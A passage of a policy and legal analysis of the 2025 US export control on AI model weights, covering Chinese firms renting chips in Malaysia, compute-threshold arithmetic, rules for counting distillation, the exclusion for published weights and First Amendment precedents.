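Suppose the rule had come into force as planned, and a company headquartered in Shanghai rented chips in Malaysia, trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sent the weights home. Suppose also that the chips were subject to US regulations and that matching the best published model would take fewer operations than this run. A run of this size is realistic, since the 36,000 B200 chips planned for ByteDance's Malaysian project could complete it in about ten weeks at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

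Whoever sold the chips to the data centre needed a licence or an exception for the sale. If the data centre is a validated end user, it now needs BIS's permission to host the run, and it is the party that breaks the rules if it doesn't ask. If the chips arrived before the new system, the data centre may not have promised anything.

Nobody needs a licence for weights when the company signs the lease, because no weights exist yet and the chips do not move. Red flag 28 applies to the landlord because its tenant is headquartered in China, and the landlord should ask what the tenant plans to do with the model.

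Training the model does not require a licence for weights either, because making an item is not exporting it. The file does not meet the definition in 4E091 until the run passes 10^26 operations, halfway through, so the company could copy an earlier checkpoint to Shanghai without a licence under this control. It would then have to finish the training in China, and it went to Malaysia because it lacked the chips to train there.

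It is less clear whether the tenant's first receipt of its own weights counts as an in-country transfer. When the training run ends, the weights are on the landlord's machines, in storage that the tenant uses over the network. If receiving them counts as a transfer, someone needs a licence for it, and BIS would presume denial because the tenant is Chinese. The landlord could not then lawfully hand over the model. Some of BIS's wording supports this reading. When BIS explained the red flag, it described a provider that trains a model for a separate company, and wrote that the weights "are transferred" to that company once the run is complete.

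The rest of BIS's explanation does not fit that reading well. BIS was describing a provider and a customer that were both in the United States, and the licence requirement for in-country transfers applies only within foreign countries, so it can hardly have been using "transfer" in its legal sense. It also advised providers to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, which would be strange if the handover already needed a licence. Finally, a transfer is a change of end user or end use, and a tenant that designed the model, supplied the data and ran the training by remote login has been the end user of the file since it was created.

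The first receipt of the weights is probably not a transfer, but BIS did not settle the point, and a cautious compute provider would have asked it. But if a front company in Malaysia rents the chips and later gives the weights to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, the end user changes and the front company needs a licence.

The requirement can also apply when the file does not move. If the company flies engineers from Beijing to Malaysia to inspect the weights, that may be a deemed reexport, which is a disclosure in one foreign country to a national of another. The exemption for permanent employees does not apply because the company is headquartered in China. The company could reply that it discloses nothing to engineers who made the model themselves, which is the same difficulty as with the first receipt.

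Sending the file to Shanghai, whether electronically or by hand, clearly requires a licence because it is a reexport of a 4E091 item from Malaysia to China. The company that sends it, here the tenant or its Malaysian subsidiary, has to apply. It cannot use the AIA exception, since both its headquarters and the destination are in China, and BIS would presume denial. The product rule cites the wrong paragraph for BIS's policy on applications, the one for chips, but that paragraph is no more favourable to a Chinese company. The landlord needs a licence only if it sends the file itself, though it could be liable for aiding the violation if it knew of the plan and helped.

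Small changes to the facts lead to quite different results:

| Change to the example | Does the company need to apply for a licence? | BIS's starting point |
|---|---|---|
| The company leaves the weights in Malaysia and answers users in China from there | No, because the weights do not move | None |
| It sends the weights to its own office in Singapore | Yes | Denial |
| The tenant is a Malaysian company and sends the weights to its own office in Singapore | Yes | Denial |
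| The tenant is a French company and sends the weights to its secure data centre in Paris | No, because the AIA exception applies | None |
| The company trains entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction | No | None |
| It publishes the weights | No | None |

### Was the control on weights worth having?

BIS justified the controls mainly by the risk of diversion, in which a model passes from a trusted holder to an untrusted one. It gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains an advanced model's weights and keeps the model's abilities permanently. This risk is a sensible reason to secure an American lab's servers tightly, but it applies less well to a Chinese tenant in Malaysia, who has stolen nothing and can already query the model from Shanghai without a licence. BIS argued more briefly for covering models made abroad, writing that weights produced outside the United States with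 American technology carry the same risks as those produced inside it, and that many foreign developers were using such technology.

Supporters could also point out that the control took little away from ordinary users, who could still use the most advanced models remotely. BIS expected the whole rule, including the much larger part on chips, to add only about 800 paperwork submissions. The threshold was also high, at 10^26 training operations. BIS knew of no published model above it at the time, and it did not control smaller models because copies were already stored around the world.

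The control would have added little for American labs beyond its security standards, because BIS judged that developers already closely guarded their most advanced closed models. A Chinese tenant would have had to ask BIS for permission and could have expected a refusal.

The control was also very broad. The list of allies left out 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. A Polish company that trained a large closed model in Warsaw on its own Nvidia chips would have faced a presumption of denial if it wanted to move the model to its own data centre in Prague. Even a company from a listed country, such as France, could use the exception only if the recipient stored the model to American security standards. And since US jurisdiction depended on which chips a developer used, a foreign developer could avoid it by buying chips from another supplier. Few good alternatives existed in 2025, but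 the US government presumably does not want to give its allies a reason to look for them.

BIS could have closed the rental gap with a narrower rule. For chips, it presumed denial for companies from China and other embargoed countries and set quotas for most of the world. If it had limited the presumption for weights to the same companies, the result in the Shanghai example would have been the same, and the Polish company could have applied without facing a presumption of denial. The objection is therefore a good one against the 2025 rule but much weaker against weight controls in general.

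### Non-enforcement and removal

Companies could use the rule's new exceptions and authorisations as soon as it took effect, but had 120 days to meet its requirements and a full year to meet the main security standards for storing weights, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) guidance page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The delay also gave critics time to organise. BIS (2025) received 67 public comments, and Morrison Foerster recount that industry and allied governments protested against the rule as a whole.

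On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. None of these objections was specific to weights, though the last applies to weights as much as to chips because both controls used the same list of allies. The Department did not argue that controlling weights was wrong in principle.

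Because BIS had only promised not to enforce the rule, 4E091 and its licence requirement stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear in this period which parts of the rule were still valid, particularly those that repeated earlier BIS guidance. BIS never enforced the requirement, so there is no record of whether a Chinese tenant would have applied for a licence, stayed out of Malaysia or sent the file anyway.

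The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the classification on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips, and presented this as formalising its decision of May 2025. Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and, more importantly for weights, the worldwide scope of the product rule for advanced chips. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and sold to a data centre in Malaysia is therefore still subject to US regulations. To control the weights produced on such chips, BIS would have to write a new classification and restore the link from the chip to the weights, but the link from American technology to the chip is already in place.

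## Which models would a control catch?

Any new control on weights would need a test for which models it covers. BIS used training compute and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The model that the Chinese engineers brought home from Malaysia was probably far below that threshold, as are the leading Chinese models whose developers have published enough figures to check.

### How BIS counted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined ECCN 4E091 as "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". Operations are the mathematical steps in pre-training and all later training, such as fine-tuning, but not in collecting and curating the data. BIS told developers to count the steps that the training requires "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations", so the count is the same on a slow machine as on a fast one.

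BIS showed the arithmetic for a simple layer with N weights. To process one piece of data, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2N operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the layer to find out how each weight should change, and this takes about twice as many, or 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and D pieces cost 6ND. In a language model the pieces of data are tokens, which gives the standard estimate:

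operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Most large Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a fraction of the weights work on any one token, so N should be the number of active parameters. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives one trillion total parameters, 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Training compute is therefore about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10^24 operations, which is 3 per cent of the threshold. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 9.3 × 10^25, just below the threshold.

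The formula slightly undercounts operations because it leaves out those used to compare tokens with one another, whose number grows with the length of the text. BIS wanted developers to count these operations, but including them would not change any of the conclusions below.

BIS chose computation because it considered this a reasonable proxy for performance, and because developers fix a "compute budget" before they start. A developer would therefore know in advance whether its model would need a licence. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model with 33 billion active parameters, describes this kind of planning. The developers had 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days, worked out how many operations that allowed, and designed the model to fit.

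### Would the Malaysian model have needed a licence?

The Korean method also gives a rough figure for the Malaysian case, where the company rented about 300 servers. The estimate needs four assumptions:

- Each server held eight chips, the usual number.
- The chips were similar to Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.
- Training used 40 per cent of that peak, about what developers achieve on a large and well-run cluster.
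- The run lasted three months.

The 2,400 chips would then have performed about 9.5 × 10^17 useful operations per second, or about 7.5 × 10^24 in three months. That is 7.5 per cent of the 10^26 threshold, which the cluster would have needed more than three years to reach.

The assumptions would have to be badly wrong to change the answer. If the servers had held B200s, and the company had done all its training with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the total would have been about 3.4 × 10^25. The same method, with 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, gives these results for other clusters:

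| Cluster | Chips | Operations in three months | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2, South Korea | 512 B200s | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.9 years |
| The Malaysian case | 2,400 H100-class chips | 7.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| ByteDance's rental in Norway | 2,304 B200s | 1.6 × 10^25 | 18 months |
| ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 2.6 × 10^26 | 5 weeks |

Of these four, only ByteDance's planned cluster could have produced a controlled model in a reasonable time. So the 2025 control would almost certainly have missed the best-documented case of a Chinese company taking home a model it had trained abroad, even if BIS had enforced the control.

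### How close are the leading Chinese models?

The Malaysian run was not small by Chinese standards. It would have been two and a half times the size of K2's pre-training. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the figures for two newer models:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5% |
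| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |

These estimates cover pre-training only. Later training would have to add nine times as much again to bring V4-Pro up to the threshold.

Kimi K3 is larger, with 104 billion active parameters according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, training K3 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Reaching 10^26 would have required about 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many. K3 was therefore probably below the threshold as well, though this is less certain.

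All of these models have published weights, which BIS exempted in any case. Their figures matter because they show what a Chinese developer can do with a given amount of computation. A closed model of the same size would also have been free to leave Malaysia, and it might have been very good. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, found that Chinese models since 2023 have been an average of seven months behind American ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* attributes this to companies with little computing power learning to use it more efficiently. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

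BIS's use of computation as a proxy for performance has a serious weakness, because BIS itself wrote that the two track each other "given a fixed model architecture", and architectures change quickly. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's data show that K3's design uses computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model with 8 or 16 billion active parameters that performs about as well as V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. If DeepSeek trained both on a similar number of tokens, the newer model took at most a third as many operations. A threshold that stays at 10^26 operations therefore lets through better models every year.

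BIS intended the threshold for the next generation of models. As a backstop to controls on chip rental, however, it was too high to catch the models Chinese companies were making.

### The moving floor

BIS expected published models to improve, and saw no point in controlling a closed model if anyone could download a better one. It therefore added a second threshold that would rise as published models improved. A closed model was exempt if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than someone would need to match the most advanced published model. "Match" meant equal performance on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", and the number of operations had to be calculated using the most efficient published training methods.

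A model needed a licence only if its training compute was above both 10^26 operations and a floor, set at the compute needed to match the best published model. Suppose that matching the best published model would take 6 × 10^25 operations. The floor is then below 10^26 and has no effect. A company now publishes a stronger model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match. The floor rises to 3 × 10^26, and closed models below it no longer need a licence, even if they needed one the day before. A year later, researchers publish a method that halves the compute needed for training. A fresh calculation would put the floor at 1.5 × 10^26, but BIS wrote that the number should not fall with algorithmic improvements, so it stays at 3 × 10^26. This gives developers some certainty, but it also means that the range of models the control covers can only narrow unless BIS rewrites the rule.

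K3's release in July 2026 shows how far one model can move the floor. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that K3 scored 57.1 on an index compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, while the next-best published model scored 51.1. Because Moonshot has described its methods, though, matching K3 should take no more operations than K3 took. If K3 took about 2 × 10^25, its release raised the floor to roughly that level, still well below 10^26, and the control would have covered the same models as before.

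BIS was inconsistent about what the floor measured. In the preamble, it promised to exempt closed models that are "less powerful" than the best published one, which is a comparison of ability, but the binding text compares numbers of operations. Suppose a developer uses 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model that turns out worse than K3. The preamble would exempt this model, but the binding text requires a licence for it because K3 can be matched with far fewer operations. A developer from Shanghai could therefore download K3 at home but could not lawfully take its own weaker model there without a licence.

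BIS also did not say which benchmarks to use or how to combine them. Another part of the rule, which AGORA reproduces, calls for an "average" instead of an "aggregate". These choices can greatly affect how advanced a model appears. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Those results make K3 look like a leap, but its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index is exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, according to *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, which also argues that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice.

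### Hard cases

The count is simple when one company trains one model from scratch on text that people wrote. Few developers now work like that.

BIS also set rules for counting synthetic data, which is text that another model has generated. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data to the training total. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of a model counted as the same model, and developers did not have to count any operation twice.

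Whether the control catches a model depends heavily on which model generated its training data. Suppose a tenant in Malaysia trains a model with 7.5 × 10^24 operations and spends a fifth of them on text from K3. Because K3's weights are public, the tenant adds only the operations used to generate the text. At two operations per active parameter per token, a trillion tokens take about 2 × 10^23 operations, which is negligible. If the tenant instead uses answers from a closed American model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, it has to add all of those operations, which brings its own small model under control.

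This is the only way the 2025 rule might have caught the Malaysian model, and on paper the rule deals with distillation surprisingly well. In practice, the tenant would have to know how much computation the American company had used, which is often a trade secret, and admit to a practice that American developers' terms restrict. The tenant could also avoid the count by publishing the data set or keeping the American model's share below 10 per cent.

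BIS left it unclear how the 10 per cent limit applies when a developer trains on data from several closed models. It wrote that if "multiple models" generated data for more than 10 per cent of the operations, only the one with the most training operations counts. This could mean more than 10 per cent from each model or from all of them combined. Four models that supply 9 per cent each would exceed the limit only if their shares are combined.

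Some developers distil their own models. Moonshot trained nine specialised teachers for K3 and then combined their abilities in one model, according to genaiassembling. Under BIS's rules, the teachers' additional training would count only if more than 10 per cent of the final model's operations used data from them. The rules are less clear about forms of distillation in which the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them, because BIS did not say whether scores are data that the teacher "generated".

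Reinforcement learning raises a similar difficulty. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to good ones. The operations that change the weights clearly count towards the training total, but those used to generate the attempts may not. BIS asked for the operations in "all steps" of training, which suggests that they count, but it excluded the collection of training data, and the attempts are also data. If training on the attempts takes more than 10 per cent of all the developer's operations, the rule on synthetic data applies and the operations used to generate them count. Below that share, it is unclear whether they do.

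The ambiguity makes little difference so far. Moonshot created 51.2 million virtual machines in which K3 could practise and take tests. If each held one attempt of 50,000 tokens, generating them all would have taken about 5 × 10^23 operations, or half a per cent of the threshold. But reinforcement learning is growing, and the ambiguity would matter more for a model already close to the threshold.

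Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. BIS did not mention merging. A merged model's total arguably includes all the training it depends on. Merging usually works well only for models that descend from the same base, and a sensible count includes that base once. If the base took 5 × 10^25 operations and two models each added 10^25, the merged model's total is 7 × 10^25. Adding the two models' separate totals of 6 × 10^25 would count the base twice and give 1.2 × 10^26.

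BIS set the threshold per model, not per data centre, so splitting a run between sites does not reduce the count. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations in Malaysia and 5 × 10^25 in Indonesia is over the threshold. Splitting the run still helps the developer, because no single data centre operator sees the total.

BIS set two 25 per cent allowances for fine-tuning, which are easy to confuse. One let approved data centres fine-tune a controlled model using up to 25 per cent of the operations used to train it, or 5 × 10^25 operations for a model that took 2 × 10^26. Exporting the resulting model still required a licence. BIS did not say whether a data centre could use the allowance again for a second round of fine-tuning.

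The other allowance covered models built from published weights. A new model was exempt unless its developer added more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the floor, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives 2 × 10^25, but this looks like a slip, since a quarter of the 10^26 threshold is 2.5 × 10^25.) BIS wanted to protect ordinary uses of open models, which are common. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that two American companies have used Kimi models. Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model.

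This allowance was more than two and a half times the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, and the 300 Malaysian servers would have needed ten months to use it up. A Chinese company could have trained K3 further in Malaysia on secret data, kept the result closed and taken it back to China without a licence under 4E091.

Compressed copies of a model are the easiest case, because BIS's note on quantization kept foreign-made copies under control. American copies should be controlled too, since storing a weight in fewer bits does not change the operations that produced it.

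### Who could check the figure?

The developer would normally have done the count itself, because exporters classify their own goods under US law and BIS made no exception for AI models. For the floor, a developer could have relied on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if they had published any. It could also have asked BIS for a classification but did not have to. A developer that counted 9 × 10^25 operations for its model could have exported it without telling anyone.

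Outsiders can check part of a model's training-compute figure when the weights are public. Anyone with the file can work out the number of active parameters, but they have to rely on the developer for the number of tokens. Without the file, their parameter estimates may be far off. Before Moonshot released K3's weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated 50 billion active parameters, less than half the true figure. Epoch AI's public database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems includes training compute, but it too depends largely on what developers disclose. BIS exempted published models and wanted to control closed ones, which are the hardest to check independently.

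The landlord is in a better position because it knows how many chips the tenant rented and for how long, which limits how many operations the tenant could have run. In three months, 2,400 H100s can perform at most about 1.9 × 10^25 16-bit operations, so a landlord in the Malaysian case could have confirmed that the run stayed below the threshold. With a larger cluster, it could not have confirmed that a run exceeded the threshold, because a tenant may spend much of its time on experiments or on serving customers. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* suggests that this is normal. The landlord also doesn't know about training at other sites or which models generated the tenant's data.

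BIS could have asked for the training logs, which record the number of tokens and the progress of the run. Logs of a months-long run are hard to fake, especially if an inspector can compare them with the landlord's bills. But BIS would first have needed a reason to open an inquiry, and then a way to get documents from a Chinese company in Malaysia. A more practical rule would require developers who rent more than a set amount of compute to report their count, with the landlord's figures attached, whether or not they think they need a licence.

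### Other ways to draw the line

BIS acknowledged that better measures than computation might become available. Each of the main candidates has its own errors:

| Test | What it misses | What it wrongly catches | The Malaysian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Strong models from efficient developers | Wasteful models weaker than a published one | Free to leave |
| A lower threshold, such as 5 × 10^24 | Small models with strong teachers, if the developer hides them | Many ordinary commercial models | Caught, if the estimate is right |
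| Capability tests | Models that their developers hold back in testing | Models that do well only on tests | Depends on its scores |
| A list of named models | Any model BIS has not heard of | Very little | Free to leave |
| The developer's headquarters | Developers behind front companies, and foreign firms that pass models on | Small, harmless models from Chinese firms | Caught, if BIS could trace the owner |

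Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 would change nothing for models below the floor, which is perhaps 2 × 10^25 now that anyone can download K3. If BIS also removed the floor, the Malaysian model would come under control, but companies could no longer take home models that are worse than K3. There may still be a case for removing the floor where a model has an unusual skill. The company in Malaysia was training partly on images and video clips, and a model that is mediocre on an average of benchmarks can be the best at one task. It would be hard to write a threshold that accounts for this.

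Capability tests come closest to measuring what the government cares about. They would catch an efficient model like V4.1-Flash or one distilled well from another model, and they would not require counting the compute used for reinforcement learning. But someone has to run the tests, and the developer of a closed model has a strong incentive to submit an early version or train the final one to do badly. The developer also cannot know the result when it signs the lease for compute. A company planning an expensive training run would much prefer a rule it can check in advance, such as a threshold on training compute.

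Naming particular models avoids nearly all the arguments about counting. This approach suits a well-known American model that the government wants to keep in the country, but it is close to useless against a tenant who trains a model without announcing it, because BIS cannot name a model it doesn't know about.

The developer's headquarters is the most relevant fact for the rental gap, because that gap concerns Chinese companies in particular. BIS already used headquarters to decide whom to refuse. Headquarters alone would be far too broad a test, because a Chinese retailer that trained a small program in Singapore to predict demand for its products would need a licence to send it to its own head office. The test also depends on tracing ownership, which the company in the Malaysian case had tried to hide.

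A test that combines the location of a company's headquarters with the computation used to train its model would work better than any single test. BIS could require a licence only from companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, and set the threshold slightly above the computation used for the best published model, now a few times 10^25 operations. A closed Chinese model well ahead of K3 would then need a licence. The Malaysian model could still be exported without one. On the assumptions above, it took about a third of the operations that K3 probably did, so unless its developer was unusually efficient or had a special purpose, the company can now download something better. This control would be useful mainly against larger training runs. To perform even 2 × 10^25 operations in three months, a tenant needs about 800 H100 servers, and a rental of that size is much harder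 to hide behind a local firm with three directors.

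## What happens when the weights are published?

A company that trains a model in Malaysia can get the weights to China by posting them on a public website, where its engineers in Shanghai can download them. Neither step would have needed a licence under the 2025 control on weights, because most US export controls do not cover published information.

### What counts as publishing

Under § 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, technology or software is published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Posting it on an open website is enough, and so is selling it by subscription to anyone who wants to pay.

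Publishing a model's weights removes them from US jurisdiction, so it no longer matters whose chips produced them. In its 2025 alert *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expected this exclusion to keep many open-weight models out of ECCN 4E091.

The upload might look like an unlicensed reexport, since the file is still unpublished when it leaves the company's server. An official set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) addressed the same worry for a scientist who wanted to send a paper to a foreign journal. The scientist needed no licence, because the regulations do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. The answer did not depend on where the scientist worked, so by the same reasoning a company could upload its weights from Johor without a licence.

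BIS went further in the diffusion rule. It ended its guidelines for approved data centres, reproduced by AGORA, by stating that nothing in "this document" would apply to or prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". It is unclear whether "this document" means the guidelines or the whole rule. The guidelines also barred approved data centres from training a controlled model for a Chinese company without BIS's permission, and no model is public while it is still being trained. A data centre that accepted such a customer because it promised to publish the model would have risked breaching the guidelines.

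A company that pre-trains a model in Malaysia and wants to finish it in China has to move the weights while they are still secret. To comply with a weight control, it would have to publish the half-finished model first, which could give competitors the same starting point months before its own product was ready. Section 734.7 allows people to share unpublished work they intend to publish, for example with co-authors, reviewers or "researchers conducting fundamental research". A developer might claim that its own laboratory in Shanghai qualifies, but that claim would be weak for a commercial product.

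Some downloadable models may not be published in the legal sense. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024) reports that Microsoft, in comments to the Commerce Department, read the regulations as requiring that a model be available "without limitation on distribution". Tencent has released several Hunyuan models under licences that forbid anyone to distribute them in the European Union. Anyone can download these files, but on a literal reading they still carry restrictions on further dissemination. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a standard open-source licence.

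### Which Chinese developers publish?

Moonshot and DeepSeek published their leading models of 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance have been more selective, and these two have the best-documented record of training abroad:

| Developer | Published | Held back | Where it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro and V4-Flash | No leading model known | In China, according to people familiar with the company |
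| Moonshot | Kimi K2 and K3 | No leading model known | Unclear for K3; reportedly gave up a lease in Indonesia |
| Alibaba | Many Qwen models | Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025 | Partly in Southeast Asia |
| ByteDance | Some smaller models | The main models behind Doubao | Partly in Southeast Asia |

Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and any of them could change its policy with its next release. Still, the exclusion for published weights weakens a weight control less than the popularity of open Chinese models might suggest. A control would not affect a company like Moonshot, which publishes its weights anyway, but it could affect Alibaba and ByteDance, which would have to publish weights they now keep private to qualify for the exclusion.

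### Would a control push developers to publish?

CSIS warned that the diffusion rule's exclusion for open-weight models could encourage "open-source migration as an escape hatch". It was mainly concerned with countries such as India and Malaysia, which faced limits on chips and might prefer open models to American supervision. The incentive was at least as strong for Chinese companies renting remote compute. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm alert, lists only the open-weight exclusion for companies from China, and every licence application faced a presumption of denial.

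A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up exclusive control of the model. Any cloud company with suitable chips can then offer the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Rivals can also train the model further and sell the result.

Suppose a closed model would earn $100 million outside China, and publishing it would cut that to $60 million. The developer gains by publishing only if it expects to earn more than $40 million in China from a model that its Chinese rivals can also run. Otherwise, it is better off leaving the weights in Singapore, or taking them home secretly and risking a penalty.

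Some companies lose much more than others by publishing their weights. Many users of ByteDance's Doubao would presumably stay even if a rival offered the same model, and a rival that downloaded the weights might not have enough chips to serve many people, though Alibaba and Tencent are well placed to try. A start-up with a good model and few customers has much more to lose, but start-ups such as Moonshot have published anyway, perhaps because it wins them attention they could not afford to buy.

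A developer could also have kept much of its exclusivity by publishing only part of its work. The 2025 rule made this possible through its allowance for models built from published ones, which ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* also describes. A company could have published a basic model from Malaysia, improved it there in secret within that allowance, and taken the improved version home without a licence. Rivals would have had only the basic model. For a company that held back its best work for commercial reasons, this would have been far better than publishing everything.

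A control would therefore probably push some developers to publish some weights, though not those of their finished products. This would partly benefit the United States, because American companies could use the published weights and the Chinese developer would lose part of its lead. But anyone could also remove the model's safeguards, and under the 2025 rule a strong enough release would have freed some closed models from control.

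### Could BIS narrow the exclusion?

BIS has already made two exceptions to the rule on published information. One covers some encryption software. The other, which dates from 2020, covers files for making guns if someone posts them online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. BIS could use the second exception as a template for a third, covering the weights of very capable models, because weights are also files that people use by loading them onto the right machine.

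In the summer of 2026, the US administration suggested that it would impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) attacked the related idea of banning the use of Chinese models in the United States. The White House seems to have been more relaxed about open models in general. Its voluntary framework for reviewing AI models leaves them out, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would likewise exempt technology already public through open-source releases.

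An exception for weights would also be hard to apply to a Chinese developer. When Moonshot uploads a model in Beijing, nothing leaves the United States. BIS would have jurisdiction only through the chips used in training, and it would need some way to punish a company that had already published the weights. The exception would work much better against American developers, but they could challenge it in court under the First Amendment.

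### Are weights speech?

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption programs and treated posting one on the internet as an export. Two academics sued the government over these rules.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the export licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning that officials could stop speech before it happened. The court found that the system gave officials too much discretion, set them no firm deadline and did not provide prompt review by a court.

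The panel did not hold that all software is speech, and it left open the status of object code, the version that a computer runs. The court withdrew the ruling a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding, though it is influential.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The government had said that he could freely export a textbook chapter containing such code on paper, but would need a licence for an electronic copy. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This ruling still stands. But the court added that source code also makes computers do things, so the government may regulate it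 if it can show that it has a substantial interest, that the harm is real and that the rule reduces that harm. The court sent the case back to the lower court because the regulations had changed, and never decided whether the export controls were constitutional.

These rulings apply poorly to weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine, which makes them more like object code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

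An essay in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, disagrees. It contends that large language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as pure speech. If so, a restriction would be much harder to defend. Another Lawfare essay, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, takes a middle position, accepting that weights and outputs may raise some First Amendment issues but denying that a chatbot's answers are best understood as one person communicating with another.

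Rozenshtein's argument seems the stronger one for the weights file, because people don't read the weights to find out what a developer thinks. It is weaker for publication as a whole, because a developer usually releases weights together with code and a technical report, and researchers study the weights to learn how the model works. The government could answer that it would restrict only the file, not the report.

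Even if courts protected weights only as much as the Sixth Circuit protected source code, the government would have to show that a ban on publishing does some good. That would be difficult for any American model weaker than the Chinese model K3, since a foreign user denied the American model could download K3 instead. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

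### How to license something that may be speech

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, agrees that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. The system would then be more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech.

The Supreme Court set out such protections for licensing systems in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, the censor, not the film distributor, must go to court to defend a ban, and the court must rule promptly.

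BIS's ordinary procedure would fail this test. The agencies involved have up to 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, who has no deadline. An applicant can appeal a refusal within the Commerce Department, but the export control statute excludes the usual judicial review. Mark and Scher describe a restriction on releasing open models as an administrative prior restraint, the defect the panel found in *Bernstein*.

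Adding the protections would burden BIS, which would have to explain to a judge, quickly and with evidence, why a particular model is dangerous. Some of that evidence might be classified. BIS could hardly do this for every release, so it would have to object only to the few models that worried it most. That may be a good thing, since requiring a licence to publish is a drastic measure and BIS should have to justify each refusal.

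A system that licensed only private transfers would need these protections less, because a company that sends a secret file from one of its offices to another is not trying to tell the public anything. The constitutional difficulty arises mainly when the government tries to stop people from publishing weights.

### Whose speech is it when the publisher is foreign?

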